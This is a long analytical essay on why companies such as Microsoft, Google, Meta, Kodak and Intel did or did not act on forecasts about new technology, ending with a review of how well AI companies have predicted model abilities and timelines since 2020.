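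Musk founded xAI, a competitor to OpenAI, in 2023. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that xAI has since merged with his rocket company, SpaceX. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued OpenAI too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

### Microsoft changes its mind

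In his email of June 2019, Scott explained that Microsoft's attempt to train its own copy of the larger version of BERT had alarmed him. Google had published the design, and the model had only 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. Even so, the job took Microsoft about six months because its computing systems were inadequate, and Google had already had the model for at least six months before Microsoft started. Scott concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

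Scott also admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" when AI labs were competing over "game-playing" stunts, and wrote, "That was a mistake." Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, takes this to mean DeepMind's work on Go. But Scott was writing about OpenAI, DeepMind and Google's own lab together, so he probably had OpenAI's work on Dota in mind too. He changed his view because these labs had used their infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

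This email became public in a different case, the US government's antitrust suit against Google. Its exhibit number begins with DX, which suggests that Google's lawyers introduced it, and they had good reason to show that a competitor envied Google's products. Most of its four pages are redacted. Scott was also arguing for spending money. Still, he was admitting a mistake to Nadella and to Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates, and people rarely do that insincerely.

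Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain "why I want us to do this". According to Nadella's deposition, Gates disagreed and wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead of betting so much on OpenAI. Nadella testified that he and Scott went ahead because they thought transformers and large language models were more promising than other approaches, but he was recalling this years later, in a lawsuit. In the public emails from 2019, fear of Google is much easier to find than a prediction about what OpenAI's models would do.

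In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest a second billion. In return it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and received a commercial licence to its technology. Hood expected that, if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make most of its money from the deal by selling OpenAI computing. Because Microsoft would get some of its investment back as cloud revenue, the investment is weaker evidence of confidence in language models than it might seem.

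The later investments are stronger evidence of what Nadella believed. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. According to GeekWire's account of his testimony in May 2026, he called the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams had to go without one. By January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was projecting a return of $92 billion on $13 billion, though Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero.

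Microsoft's refusal of OpenAI's Dota request was reasonable on the evidence available in January 2018. People knew OpenAI for playing games, and its founders said that self-play was the way forward. GPT was still five months away and BERT nine. Microsoft had also lost money on the earlier deal without learning anything useful from it. An executive who approved the request would have been backing OpenAI for its work on games, not for the language models that later made it successful. It is also hard to judge how well Microsoft chose between labs, because nobody has published the emails in which it turned down labs that later failed.

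The refusal also did Microsoft little harm. It got exclusive cloud rights and a licence eighteen months later, though it could easily have lost OpenAI to Amazon in the meantime.

Critics can fairly reply that $150 million was a small sum for a company that earned more than $20 billion a year, and that Altman had offered to share the technology. Nadella had also noticed that OpenAI was working at a scale nobody at Microsoft had tried. This was the most important information, but his colleagues mostly discussed cost, publicity and AGI.

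Microsoft's neglect of its own research is harder to defend. It had worked with Hinton in 2009 and had seen deep networks cut speech recognition errors by about a third. Yet ten years later Scott described the core deep learning teams inside its search, vision and speech groups as "very small", and said their ambitions were limited too. Microsoft had not built the computers it needed to train BERT, and OpenAI's work on video games was not the reason.

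### Two companies find the same curve

By 2019 there was also public evidence that larger models would keep improving. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to the resources used in training it. For computation, it has the form

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^(−*b*) + *c*

Here *L* is the model's average error when it predicts text it has not seen, and *C* is the amount of computation used to train it. The positive numbers *a*, *b* and *c* come from fitting the curve to existing models. *a* sets the height of the curve, *b* determines how quickly the error falls as computation grows, and *c* is the error that would remain even with unlimited computation, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next.

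For language models, *b* is about 0.05. If *c* is small enough to ignore, ten times as much computation cuts the error by about 11 per cent, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much. The returns are poor but predictable, so a lab can train a series of small models, draw the curve and estimate the error of a very expensive model before paying to train it, as OpenAI later did with GPT-4. The lab cannot predict from the curve what a model with that error will be able to do.

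Curves of this kind are older than the current AI companies. In 1993 a Bell Labs group that included Jackel and Vapnik used one to predict which networks would be worth training on a large dataset. Neither man mentioned the curve in their bet two years later.

In December 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, published *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on increasingly large datasets, and in all four the error fell along a similar curve. Better model designs lowered the curve but did not make it steeper. They pointed out that companies could use these curves to set targets and to decide how much data and computing power to buy.

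OpenAI published its version, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, in January 2020. Jared Kaplan and colleagues used transformers and measured the effect of computation and model size as well as data. Some of the trends they found held over a range of more than a millionfold. Within months OpenAI released GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, its model from the previous year.

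Baidu's discussions about its paper are not public, so its reasons for not doing the same have to be inferred. Timing probably mattered a great deal. In 2017 each of Baidu's models did one job, so a lower error meant a slightly better translator or speech recogniser, at a steeply rising cost. By 2020 OpenAI knew from GPT-2 that a model trained only to predict text could also summarise and translate a little without being trained for either task. This made the same curve far more valuable, because a company could spread the cost of one large model over many uses. OpenAI also used transformers, which were easier to train at large scale than the recurrent networks in Baidu's language tests.

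People who believed in scaling were also leaving Baidu. Andrew Ng, who had led its AI research, left in March 2017. Dario Amodei, who had worked on speech recognition there, later helped lead the research behind GPT-3 at OpenAI. Heewoo Jun, who co-wrote Baidu's paper, also went on to OpenAI and worked on scaling laws. Unlike Baidu, OpenAI had no search engine or advertising business to fund. Its founders had been telling each other since 2017 that they would need far more hardware every year, and Microsoft began paying for it in July 2019.

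However, DeepMind researchers showed in 2022 that labs relying on OpenAI's curve had made their models too large and trained them on too little text for a given computing budget. Brin thinks scaling gets too much credit and says that better algorithms have contributed more than larger computers over the last decade.

### The chatbots Google did not release

Google had working chatbots well before ChatGPT. The fullest account is Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report from March 2023. Google's co-founder Larry Page hired Ray Kurzweil, who later built several chatbots, including one based on a character from a novel he was writing. Around 2018 an engineer, Daniel De Freitas, began a more ambitious chatbot, Meena, as a side project. In January 2020 Google published a paper describing Meena, which it had trained on 40 billion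 words of social media conversations.

The team wanted to let outsiders try Meena, at least in a limited way, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. According to Gaurav Nemade, the project's first product manager, Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, then joined De Freitas. They gave the program more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. They also tried to get it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month, and asked for a public demonstration.

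In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented two recorded conversations in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane, but the public could not use LaMDA. Pichai asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay but did not promise to release it, and they left late that year to start a chatbot company, Character.

People who heard De Freitas and Shazeer at Google say the two men predicted that chatbots would revolutionise how people searched the internet and used computers. These people spoke after ChatGPT became famous, so they may remember the forecast as better than it was. But both men gave up senior jobs at one of the world's richest companies a year before it was clear how popular chatbots would be, which is good evidence that they believed what they predicted.

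Google had several reasons to hold back. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot called Tay after users goaded it into expressing support for Hitler. Nemade says in Kantrowitz's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* that leaders were always thinking about public relations and that Tay remained a concern for the project. Current and former employees told the Journal that executives feared damage to Google's reputation and to search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion. Google considered a release in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had decided that LaMDA was sentient, says the company dropped the idea when his claims began to cause controversy inside Google. Google's own explanation was that a research prototype is far from a product that is safe for everyday use.

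Brin said more bluntly that Google was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things" and that OpenAI had the insight to go ahead.

The executives were right that chatbots would say dumb things. When Microsoft and Google showed their chatbots in February 2023, both chatbots made factual errors, and Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations after its chatbot gave some users disturbing answers. Safety was also more than a public relations problem, as families later sued Character over the deaths of teenagers who had used its chatbots. But Google's leaders seem to have underestimated how much people would tolerate. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release on 30 November 2022, even though it often made things up.

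OpenAI did not foresee this either. Altman described ChatGPT as a "research preview" of existing technology, and two OpenAI board members found out about the release on Twitter. Early in 2023 he told Nadella that OpenAI had reached its limit of six million daily users and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. OpenAI released its chatbot because it was willing to find out what would happen, and it had much less to lose than Google if the release went badly.

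By the end of January 2023 Google had ordered an AI group to prioritise responding to ChatGPT, according to a memo that CNBC reported and Fortune (2023) quoted. Nemade is convinced that Google would not otherwise have released its chatbot. Brin attributes much of Google's subsequent recovery to the research, chips and data centres it had paid for over the previous decade. Google had misjudged when to release a chatbot, but its earlier spending on computing made that mistake much easier to correct.

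Google also brought Shazeer back in 2024, in a deal with Character that the Wall Street Journal valued at $2.7 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that he left again in June 2026, this time for OpenAI. Google's shares fell more than 5 per cent on the news that he and another leading researcher were leaving.

### Yann LeCun disagrees with Meta

Yann LeCun, who had witnessed the bet at Bell Labs, joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 to set up its AI lab. He had good reason to trust his own judgement over the majority's, because the network that surprised the field by winning the 2012 image competition was a much larger version of a design he had developed about 20 years earlier.

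LeCun thought large language models were a mistake. He argued that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, so a system that learns only from text can't reach human intelligence. In January 2022 he gave a testable example on Lex Fridman's podcast. Everybody knows that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object will move too, but he said that no text explains this and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

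LeCun remained sceptical of large language models, and in February 2023 he called them an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI. That same month Meta released LLaMA, a family of these models from his own lab. In 2025 Meta spent more than $14 billion on a 49 per cent stake in the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new lab at Meta. LeCun left at the end of that year and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, which builds systems that learn how the world behaves from video and other sensory data.

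His specific prediction was wrong, and language models now do far more than he expected. His broader claim, that human-level intelligence will need another approach, has no date and is much harder to refute, particularly now that the leading models also learn from images and by trial and error. Meta's spending shows that its managers disagreed with their chief AI scientist for at least three years, so neither his speeches nor its budget alone can establish what the company foresaw.

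## Why does foresight inside a company so often fail to move its money?

Meta's chief AI scientist made one forecast, and the managers who controlled the company's budget acted on another. The managers' forecast has held up better so far, but at Xerox and Google some researchers who turned out to be right could not get their companies to act. Perhaps their managers did not believe them. A manager can also fully believe a forecast and still have a good reason to spend the money on something else.

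### What an incumbent stands to lose

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described the replacement effect, in which a company has less incentive to develop a product that would displace one of its own. This effect helped keep AT&T out of packet switching.

A company's managers can accept everything their researchers tell them about a new technology and still be right not to fund it, because the new product may replace profits the company already expects. Suppose its old product will earn $100 million over the rest of its life, and a new product for the same customers would earn $120 million but cost $50 million to develop. A newcomer who took the whole market would make $70 million after paying for development. The incumbent would end up $30 million worse off, because the new product would earn only $20 million more than the old one.

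The calculation changes if a rival might launch the new product first. Suppose this would cut the incumbent's profit to $30 million, and call the chance of it happening *p*. In millions of dollars, an incumbent that does nothing can expect

100(1 − *p*) + 30*p* = 100 − 70*p*

An incumbent that develops the product keeps the rival out and gets 120 − 50 = 70. Developing it is better when 70 is more than 100 − 70*p*, that is, when *p* is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

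Managers who put the chance of a rival at 20 per cent should expect $86 million from doing nothing, and should turn the project down. At 80 per cent they should expect only $44 million, and should approve it. The technology is the same in both cases, and only the forecast about rivals differs. The decision also depends on how much damage a rival would do. If the incumbent would keep $60 million after a rival entered, instead of $30 million, development pays only when the chance of entry is above 75 per cent. Researchers are seldom the best people to estimate either number, as PARC's misjudgement of Apple showed.

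In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that an incumbent can have more reason to invest than a newcomer. Two competitors usually earn less between them than one monopolist would, because competition lowers prices. Suppose the incumbent would earn $120 million as a monopolist, but if the newcomer entered, the incumbent would earn $30 million and the newcomer $70 million. Leaving aside development costs, the newcomer would pay at most $70 million for a patent on the new product. The incumbent would pay up to $90 million, the difference between 120 and 30, to remain a monopolist, and it might never use the patent.

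This argument works best when the invention is already available to the highest bidder. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that the result can reverse when nobody knows who will succeed or when. An incumbent keeps collecting its old profits until somebody succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry than a newcomer with no existing profits. Most long-range research is closer to Reinganum's case.

All these economists treat a company as one person doing a calculation. Google's executives did worry that chatbots would hurt search advertising, but they also worried that a chatbot would embarrass the company, and the researchers who wanted to release one did not have to answer for either. Explaining who wins such an argument requires looking inside the company.

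### Engineers, customers and budgets

Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark argued in 1990 that engineers organise their knowledge around the product they already make. One team knows the lens, another knows the motor, and the teams talk to each other about what has mattered in the past. If a rival uses much the same parts but connects them differently, each team sees little new. Henderson and Clark studied companies that made machines for printing circuit patterns on silicon wafers, an industry in which newcomers repeatedly overtook the leader. Canon redesigned how the parts worked together and built a machine that performed much better than one from Kasper, an early leader. Kasper's engineers examined Canon's machine and dismissed it as a copy of their own.

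This explains why experts can miss something in front of them, but it came from one small industry and does not explain cases in which a company's own engineers built the new product first. Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School tried to explain those cases. His best-known example is Seagate, which made 5.25-inch disk drives for desktop computers. By 1985 its engineers had built working 3.5-inch drives. Seagate's marketing staff showed them to existing customers, who wanted more storage, not a smaller drive. Managers lowered their sales forecasts and shelved the project, while a new company, Conner Peripherals, sold small drives to makers of portable computers. Christensen concluded that well-run companies fund projects their current customers ask for, and that the people who will want the new product are not yet customers.

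Christensen's critics think he chose examples that suited his theory. The historian Jill Lepore pointed out in the *New Yorker* in 2014 that Seagate survived its supposed mistake and kept growing. A year later, Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked experts about 77 cases from Christensen's books and found that only seven fitted all four main parts of his theory. Seagate is still an example of how a sound prototype can lose its funding, but it isn't evidence that companies which listen to their customers usually do worse as a result.

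Some research has no customer. A business unit will defend a project it needs, but nobody outside the lab has much reason to defend one whose market is 20 years away, and such a project has to survive several changes of management. In their study of physicists in industry, Anderson and Butler found that research budgets and organisation changed with the economy, new managers and management fashions, and that researchers had less time than before to produce results.

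One remedy is to make business units pay for research, as General Electric did in the late 1980s, but they will then buy what they need now, which brings back Christensen's problem. Anderson and Butler found that companies did not agree on how to organise research, and some were still looking for the best mix of central, long-term work and short-term work for existing products.

Managers may also be poor judges of new ideas. In 2016, Justin Berg asked 339 circus professionals to watch videos of new acts and predict how well audiences would like them, then compared their predictions with the reactions of more than 13,000 members of the public. People who created acts were better than managers at predicting the success of other people's novel ideas, but not of their own. A circus audience can react to an act in minutes, so the study is weak evidence about technology whose success takes decades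 to judge. But it suggests that a research director has good reason to discount the predictions of researchers who ask for money, since they are judging their own ideas, and to ask other researchers instead.

### Asking employees to bet

Prediction markets combine the forecasts of many people. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, such as $1 if a product is ready by the end of June. A price of 30 cents means that the traders collectively put the chance at about 30 per cent. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2013), Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, which makes fuels, chemicals and other materials. In the version published in 2015, Koch is an anonymous "Firm X".

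Google set up its prediction markets mainly to forecast quarterly company goals, such as the number of Gmail users or whether a project would finish on time, but about half of the questions were about outside news or just for fun. Ford used its markets to predict weekly sales of six vehicle lines and whether focus groups would like proposed features. Koch used its markets to predict commodity prices, economic statistics and political events. Employees traded with play money for small prizes or, at Koch, only for reputation.

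| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Mean squared error, compared with experts | 27% lower (demand) | 26% lower (sales) | 8–9% lower (economic data) |

The markets did better than the experts at all three companies, though this was a harder test at Ford than at Google and Koch. Ford plans production around its forecasts, so it employed professional forecasters. But the comparison there covered only 13 weeks, and a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten if the market and the forecasters were equally good. At Google and Koch, most of the expert forecasts were by-products of setting up the markets. The organisers asked someone knowledgeable to divide the possible results into equally likely ranges, and that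 person may not have tried very hard.

Traders in Google's internal prediction markets were too optimistic, especially about their own work. Other things being equal, they priced contracts on projects finishing on time about 24 percentage points too high, but they showed no clear optimism about demand. People working on a project, and their friends, tended to bet that it would succeed. Other programmers bet against them and made better returns. New employees were optimistic too. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) had already found that the optimism grew on days when Google's share price rose, and that people who sat within a few feet of each other traded alike. By the end of the period the optimism had largely disappeared, as experienced traders learned to bet against it and unsuccessful ones dropped out.

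Ford's markets on new features were much worse. Traders gave middling prices to features that divided employees, but none of those features reached the required level of interest in focus groups. After about two weeks, Ford stopped using focus-group results to settle the bets, so nobody can tell whether its traders would have improved.

Managers sometimes acted on prediction market prices. Ford said in 2011 that trading in its market had led it to decide against a bicycle carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner. At Google, a senior executive told a company meeting that the firm had failed for six straight quarters to hire a leader for an important new project, and that employees had bet heavily against the hire. Google changed its plans for the team and hired a leader that quarter. This is only an anecdote. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to test the effect of the markets by choosing at random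 which goals had one, but Google had too few goals for the test to detect any plausible effect. Cowgill had also helped create Google's markets, so he had some interest in their success.

The companies discontinued their internal prediction markets even though the forecasts were accurate. According to the blog Information Transfer Economics (2015), the economist Robin Hanson objected that, because the markets had been discontinued, whether they "worked" depends on what one means. Hanson had designed the trading system that Ford and Koch used, so he was not hostile to the idea. Google later started a new internal market, according to *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021).

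Cowgill and Zitzewitz knew of four companies where senior managers had closed or restricted a market after it predicted trouble for a project. One of these projects became a famous failure, which they could not name. They suggest several reasons. Executives may not want an early measure of a project that is going badly. They may already know about the trouble and fear that the market will discourage everyone else. In a public company, a reliable forecast of failure may count as inside information, and the company would then have to disclose it or stop employees from trading on it. Google never ran markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue.

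These results show that employees often have useful information that their managers lack or would prefer not to spread. But most of the questions were settled within weeks or months, so the results don't show that employees can forecast ten years ahead. Traders also soon learned how accurate their forecasts were, which a researcher who predicts the end of film in 20 years can't do.

### Kodak saw it coming

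Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, found that Kodak had foreseen digital photography and spent heavily on it. They used company documents, financial filings and interviews with 27 people whose careers at Kodak averaged 24 years to check the common story that Kodak invented the digital camera, ignored it to protect film, and went bankrupt in 2012.

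Steve Sasson, a Kodak engineer, built a portable digital camera in 1975. It recorded 10,000 pixels, far too few for a good photograph. In a 1976 technical report, which Vinokurova and Kapoor quote in another draft from 2022, Sasson imagined a small colour camera with removable electronic memory, whose pictures people could send over ordinary communication lines. He was right about all of this but didn't say when it would happen.

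By 1978, Kodak's forecasters expected digital photography to replace film in the 2000s. Sales of digital cameras caught up with those of film cameras in 2002. The forecasters had named the right decade more than 20 years ahead, which almost nobody at Bell Labs or PARC managed to do.

From the early 1980s, Kodak acted on this forecast by spending about a third of its research budget on digital technology. Its engineers built the first sensor with more than a million pixels in 1986, and in 1991 Kodak began selling professional digital cameras for $20,000 or more. It set up separate business units for digital products, as management experts recommended, and hired George Fisher from the electronics company Motorola as chief executive. In 2004 and 2005 it sold more digital cameras in the United States than any other company.

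Kodak's managers were ahead of what informed people expected at the time, and outsiders did not think the company was spending too little. *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025) quotes a securities analyst, Ty Govatos, who complained of Kodak's "10-year panic in electronic photography" and put its cost at $200 million to $400 million a year.

Vinokurova and Kapoor give three reasons the spending did not save the company. Film was so profitable that everything else looked like a failure by comparison. Knowledge at Wharton's *What's Wrong with This Picture* puts the profit margin on film at around 80 per cent. Managers were also unsure when people would buy digital cameras, what they would do with the pictures and how anyone would make money from them. Finally, film kept selling well for so long that it seemed safer than it was.

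Kodak's 1978 forecast had been very good, but the company was still unsure about timing. A forecast of "the 2000s" doesn't help a manager decide how many cameras to make in 1995. Fisher expected the digital business to break even in 1997, but it lost $440 million that year. "We thought that digital would come fast," he said later. Early digital cameras were expensive, and some needed ten batteries to take 70 pictures. While it waited, Kodak joined four Japanese companies in launching a new type of film and camera with some digital features. They expected to sell eight million of these cameras in 1997 but sold fewer than half that number. Kodak's digital camera business didn't make money until 2003, shortly before phones began to replace digital cameras.

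### Was it really not inertia?

Former managers have good reason to tell interviewers that they saw the change coming and did their best, so Vinokurova and Kapoor checked what people told them against documents from the time. But some of their evidence fits the older explanation, the replacement effect. In the late 1970s Sasson's supervisor asked Douglass Harvey, the head of their division, whether Sasson should continue working on the camera. Harvey replied, "Yes, and I hope you will fail." Vinokurova and Kapoor also write that managers tried to postpone the change in amateur photography and cinema film, their most profitable markets, because they had no clear plan for making money from digital products.

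Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's digital division from 1997 to 2003, denies that Kodak held back digital products to protect film. He writes in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, that senior managers constantly tracked how fast digital was replacing film. Stephen Waybright, an engineer at Kodak from 1983 to 1997, disagrees in a comment below the article. He says that by 1993 his team could have let owners of Apple computers order prints from a Kodak centre for next-day delivery, but Kodak wanted only digital products that would not compete with film. Both may be right, since Waybright left the year Shih arrived.

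Even so, a bolder Kodak probably would not have kept its profits. Making colour film meant coating plastic with up to 24 layers of chemicals in the dark, and only Fuji and Agfa could seriously compete. Shih points out that a good engineer can build a digital camera from parts anyone can buy. Dozens of companies did so, and prices fell. In the earlier example the new product earned more than the old one, but digital cameras earned Kodak much less than film. If the new product in the example would earn only $60 million, developing it would leave the incumbent with $10 million, less than the $30 million it would keep by letting a rival in. No forecast about rivals could then justify the investment. The incumbent would do better to collect its profits from film while they lasted.

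Kodak also tried to move money out of photography and into copiers. Its first plain-paper copier, introduced in 1975, was so good that a future head of Xerox compared its effect on his company to that of an atomic bomb. By 1978 Kodak had more than half of the high-volume copier market. But Xerox had far more salespeople and spent almost as much on copier research as Kodak spent on all its research. Xerox redesigned its products and factories, and by 1984 Kodak's share had fallen below 20 per cent. Kodak had been right about the technology and the demand but had underestimated how Xerox would respond to its success.

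In 1988 Kodak paid $5.1 billion for a drug company, Sterling, hoping to find medicines among the 500,000 chemicals Kodak had developed for film. Other drug companies then merged into much larger rivals, and the debt from the purchase left Kodak too little to spend on research. Kodak sold the business in pieces in 1994 for about $6.2 billion to concentrate on photography.

Kodak's worst forecast was that people would keep printing their pictures. Shih writes that its managers did not fully grasp how badly digital photography would hurt printing. In 2007 Kodak launched a line of home printers with cheap ink, partly because industry forecasters expected people to print more and more digital pictures. Apple released the iPhone the same year, and people increasingly looked at their pictures on screens instead.

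Fuji's survival is the best evidence that Kodak could have done better. Fuji faced the same decline in film sales and spent a similar share of its sales on research, but it survived, partly by using its knowledge of chemicals and coatings in other products. Kodak had tried something similar when it bought the drug company Sterling, so Fuji's managers may have chosen better or had better luck, and one survivor is not enough to tell which.

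### How Intel left memory chips

Gordon Moore's company, Intel, began in 1968 as a maker of memory chips and dominated the market in the early 1970s. Japanese companies then learned to make the chips more cheaply and with fewer defects. Robert Burgelman of Stanford's business school found that Intel's share of the market for the main type of memory fell from more than 80 per cent in 1974 to a few per cent ten years later.

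Intel required its factories to prioritize the products that earned the most per wafer of silicon. Microprocessors earned more than memory, so production managers gradually gave them more factory space. They could do this without approval from senior managers or a forecast of how important personal computers would become. Senior managers, meanwhile, still gave memory about a third of the research budget, so Intel's production and research spending suggested different expectations about its future.

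Intel formally decided to leave the memory chip business in 1985. Andrew Grove, then Intel's president, recalled in his 1996 book *Only the Paranoid Survive* that he asked Moore what a new chief executive would do if the board threw them both out. Moore said he would get Intel out of memory chips, and Grove asked why they should not do it themselves. Grove published this account 11 years later, after the decision had made Intel rich, but Burgelman's account of the factories does not depend on it.

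Intel's managers could already see that memory chips were losing money and microprocessors were growing, and they acted on that. Intel could sell more microprocessors without destroying its own profits because they did not replace memory chips. Funding whatever was already doing well would have been a disaster at Kodak, where it would have sent even more money to film. Longer-range forecasts have changed spending mainly where the forecaster controlled the budget, as Mervin Kelly did when he hired physicists at Bell Labs and Roy Vagelos did when he chose between cholesterol drugs at Merck.

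### When ignoring the lab makes sense

A research director hears many forecasts, and most of them are wrong. Suppose six researchers each ask for $10 million, and a project earns $50 million if the forecast behind it is right and nothing if it is wrong. If one in six is right, which is about how often the RAND experts of the 1960s got an event and its rough date right, funding all six costs $60 million and brings in $50 million, so the director should refuse them all. Years later, the researcher who was right can truthfully say that the company ignored a correct forecast, and the other five will have no reason to write about theirs.

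If a success is worth $100 million, the director should fund all six researchers and expect five to fail. Even at $50 million, funding makes sense if the director can narrow the six down to two, with the right one still among them, because the two would cost only $20 million. To do that, a director needs to know how often each researcher has been right before. The planner who started Koch's prediction market wanted it partly because it kept this kind of record. He thought his colleagues were too sure of themselves and rarely faced up to their mistakes.

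## How well have AI companies forecast AI since 2020?

AI companies can forecast a new model's training error, and OpenAI has done so very accurately. They are worse at forecasting which tasks the model will be able to do. Their leaders also predict when AI will reach some level of ability, and the few predictions precise enough to grade were too early. Outside experts have often predicted dates that were too late.

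### OpenAI predicts GPT-4's error

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was too expensive to train repeatedly with different settings. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), engineers trained much smaller models by the same methods, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. They fitted the scaling-law formula to the small models' errors and extended the curve to GPT-4. They measured error on OpenAI's own program code, which they had kept out of the training data. They made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any of its results, and the finished model's error fell very close to the curve.

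Moore had extended his line about a thousandfold over ten years, and its accuracy depended on a whole industry. OpenAI extended its curve ten-thousandfold, but it could check the forecast within months and controlled nearly everything that could have made GPT-4 deviate from it. OpenAI announced the forecast and the result together, so outsiders cannot verify when it made the forecast, and it would have had little reason to publish a failed one. It also kept GPT-4's size and computation secret.

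A forecast of training error also says less about a model than it might seem to. If *b* is 0.05, ten thousand times as much computation multiplies the reducible error (the part above *c*) by

10,000^(−0.05) = 10^(−0.2) ≈ 0.63

so about 63 per cent of it is left. Nobody can tell from this number whether the model will be able to write a working program or pass a law exam.

The effect of a drop that size depends on the task. Suppose a model gets 10 per cent of the steps in a task wrong, and any mistake ruins the result. Suppose its rate of mistakes then falls to 63 per cent of what it was, or 6.3 per cent. (It might not fall by this much, because the formula measures how well a model predicts text.) On a task with one step, the success rate rises from 90 to about 94 per cent, which few users would notice. With 20 steps it rises from 12 to 27 per cent. With 50 steps it rises more than sevenfold,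 from 0.5 to about 4 per cent, though the model still nearly always fails.

### From error to ability

OpenAI also tried to forecast an ability directly, using HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that solve it. OpenAI found that, averaged over a group of problems, pass rates roughly followed

−mean[log(*pass rate*)] = *αC*^(−*k*)

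where *C* is computation and *α* and *k* are positive numbers fitted to smaller models. The left-hand side is zero when a model solves every problem every time. The engineers recorded their predictions before GPT-4 had finished training, using models with at most a thousandth of its computation.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and OpenAI reports that the predictions for four of the other five were almost as good. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method needs problems that the small models sometimes solve, because nobody can estimate a pass rate from attempts that all fail. It therefore can't forecast abilities that the small models lack altogether, which are the ones a company would most like to know about in advance.

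A trend can also reverse. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had got worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 did much better. GPT-4's gains on exams were also uneven. It scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, up from around the 10th for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. But both models scored below the 5th percentile at competitive programming and around the 54th in the writing section of a graduate admissions test. OpenAI published no advance predictions for any of these exams.

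Later research found that task results are only sometimes predictable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) pooled existing data and found that results closely fitted a simple scaling law in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews this work and suggests that prediction can succeed when the training data stay the same. A 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that training error then corresponds closely to ability, even if researchers change the model's size or design. This may be part of why OpenAI's HumanEval forecast worked, since the small models were trained the same way as GPT-4. But companies try to improve their data between models, and the relationship may then no longer hold.

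The best recent results come from forecasting with a neural network. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes one that learned from publicly available models and predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for a conventional curve. It relies partly on a model's accuracy earlier in training, so it is better suited to forecasting the rest of a training run than to deciding whether to start one.

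In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that a company can test a model beforehand but cannot really know what it can do until a million people are using it.

### What company leaders predicted

Amodei was much more definite about dates in the same conversation, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). The table grades forecasts by him and other leaders whose deadlines have passed or are close. Musk's forecast comes from Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, and Mark Zuckerberg's from Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025). Reporters picked out most of these claims because they were striking, so more cautious forecasts are probably missing.

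| Date | Who | Claim | Deadline | Grade on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Musk, xAI | AI is more intelligent than any single human | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| March 2025 | Amodei, Anthropic | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | June to September 2025 | Too early |
| March 2025 | Amodei, Anthropic | AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | No grade: "may" rules nothing out |
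| March 2025 | Anthropic | "Powerful AI systems will emerge" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Still open |
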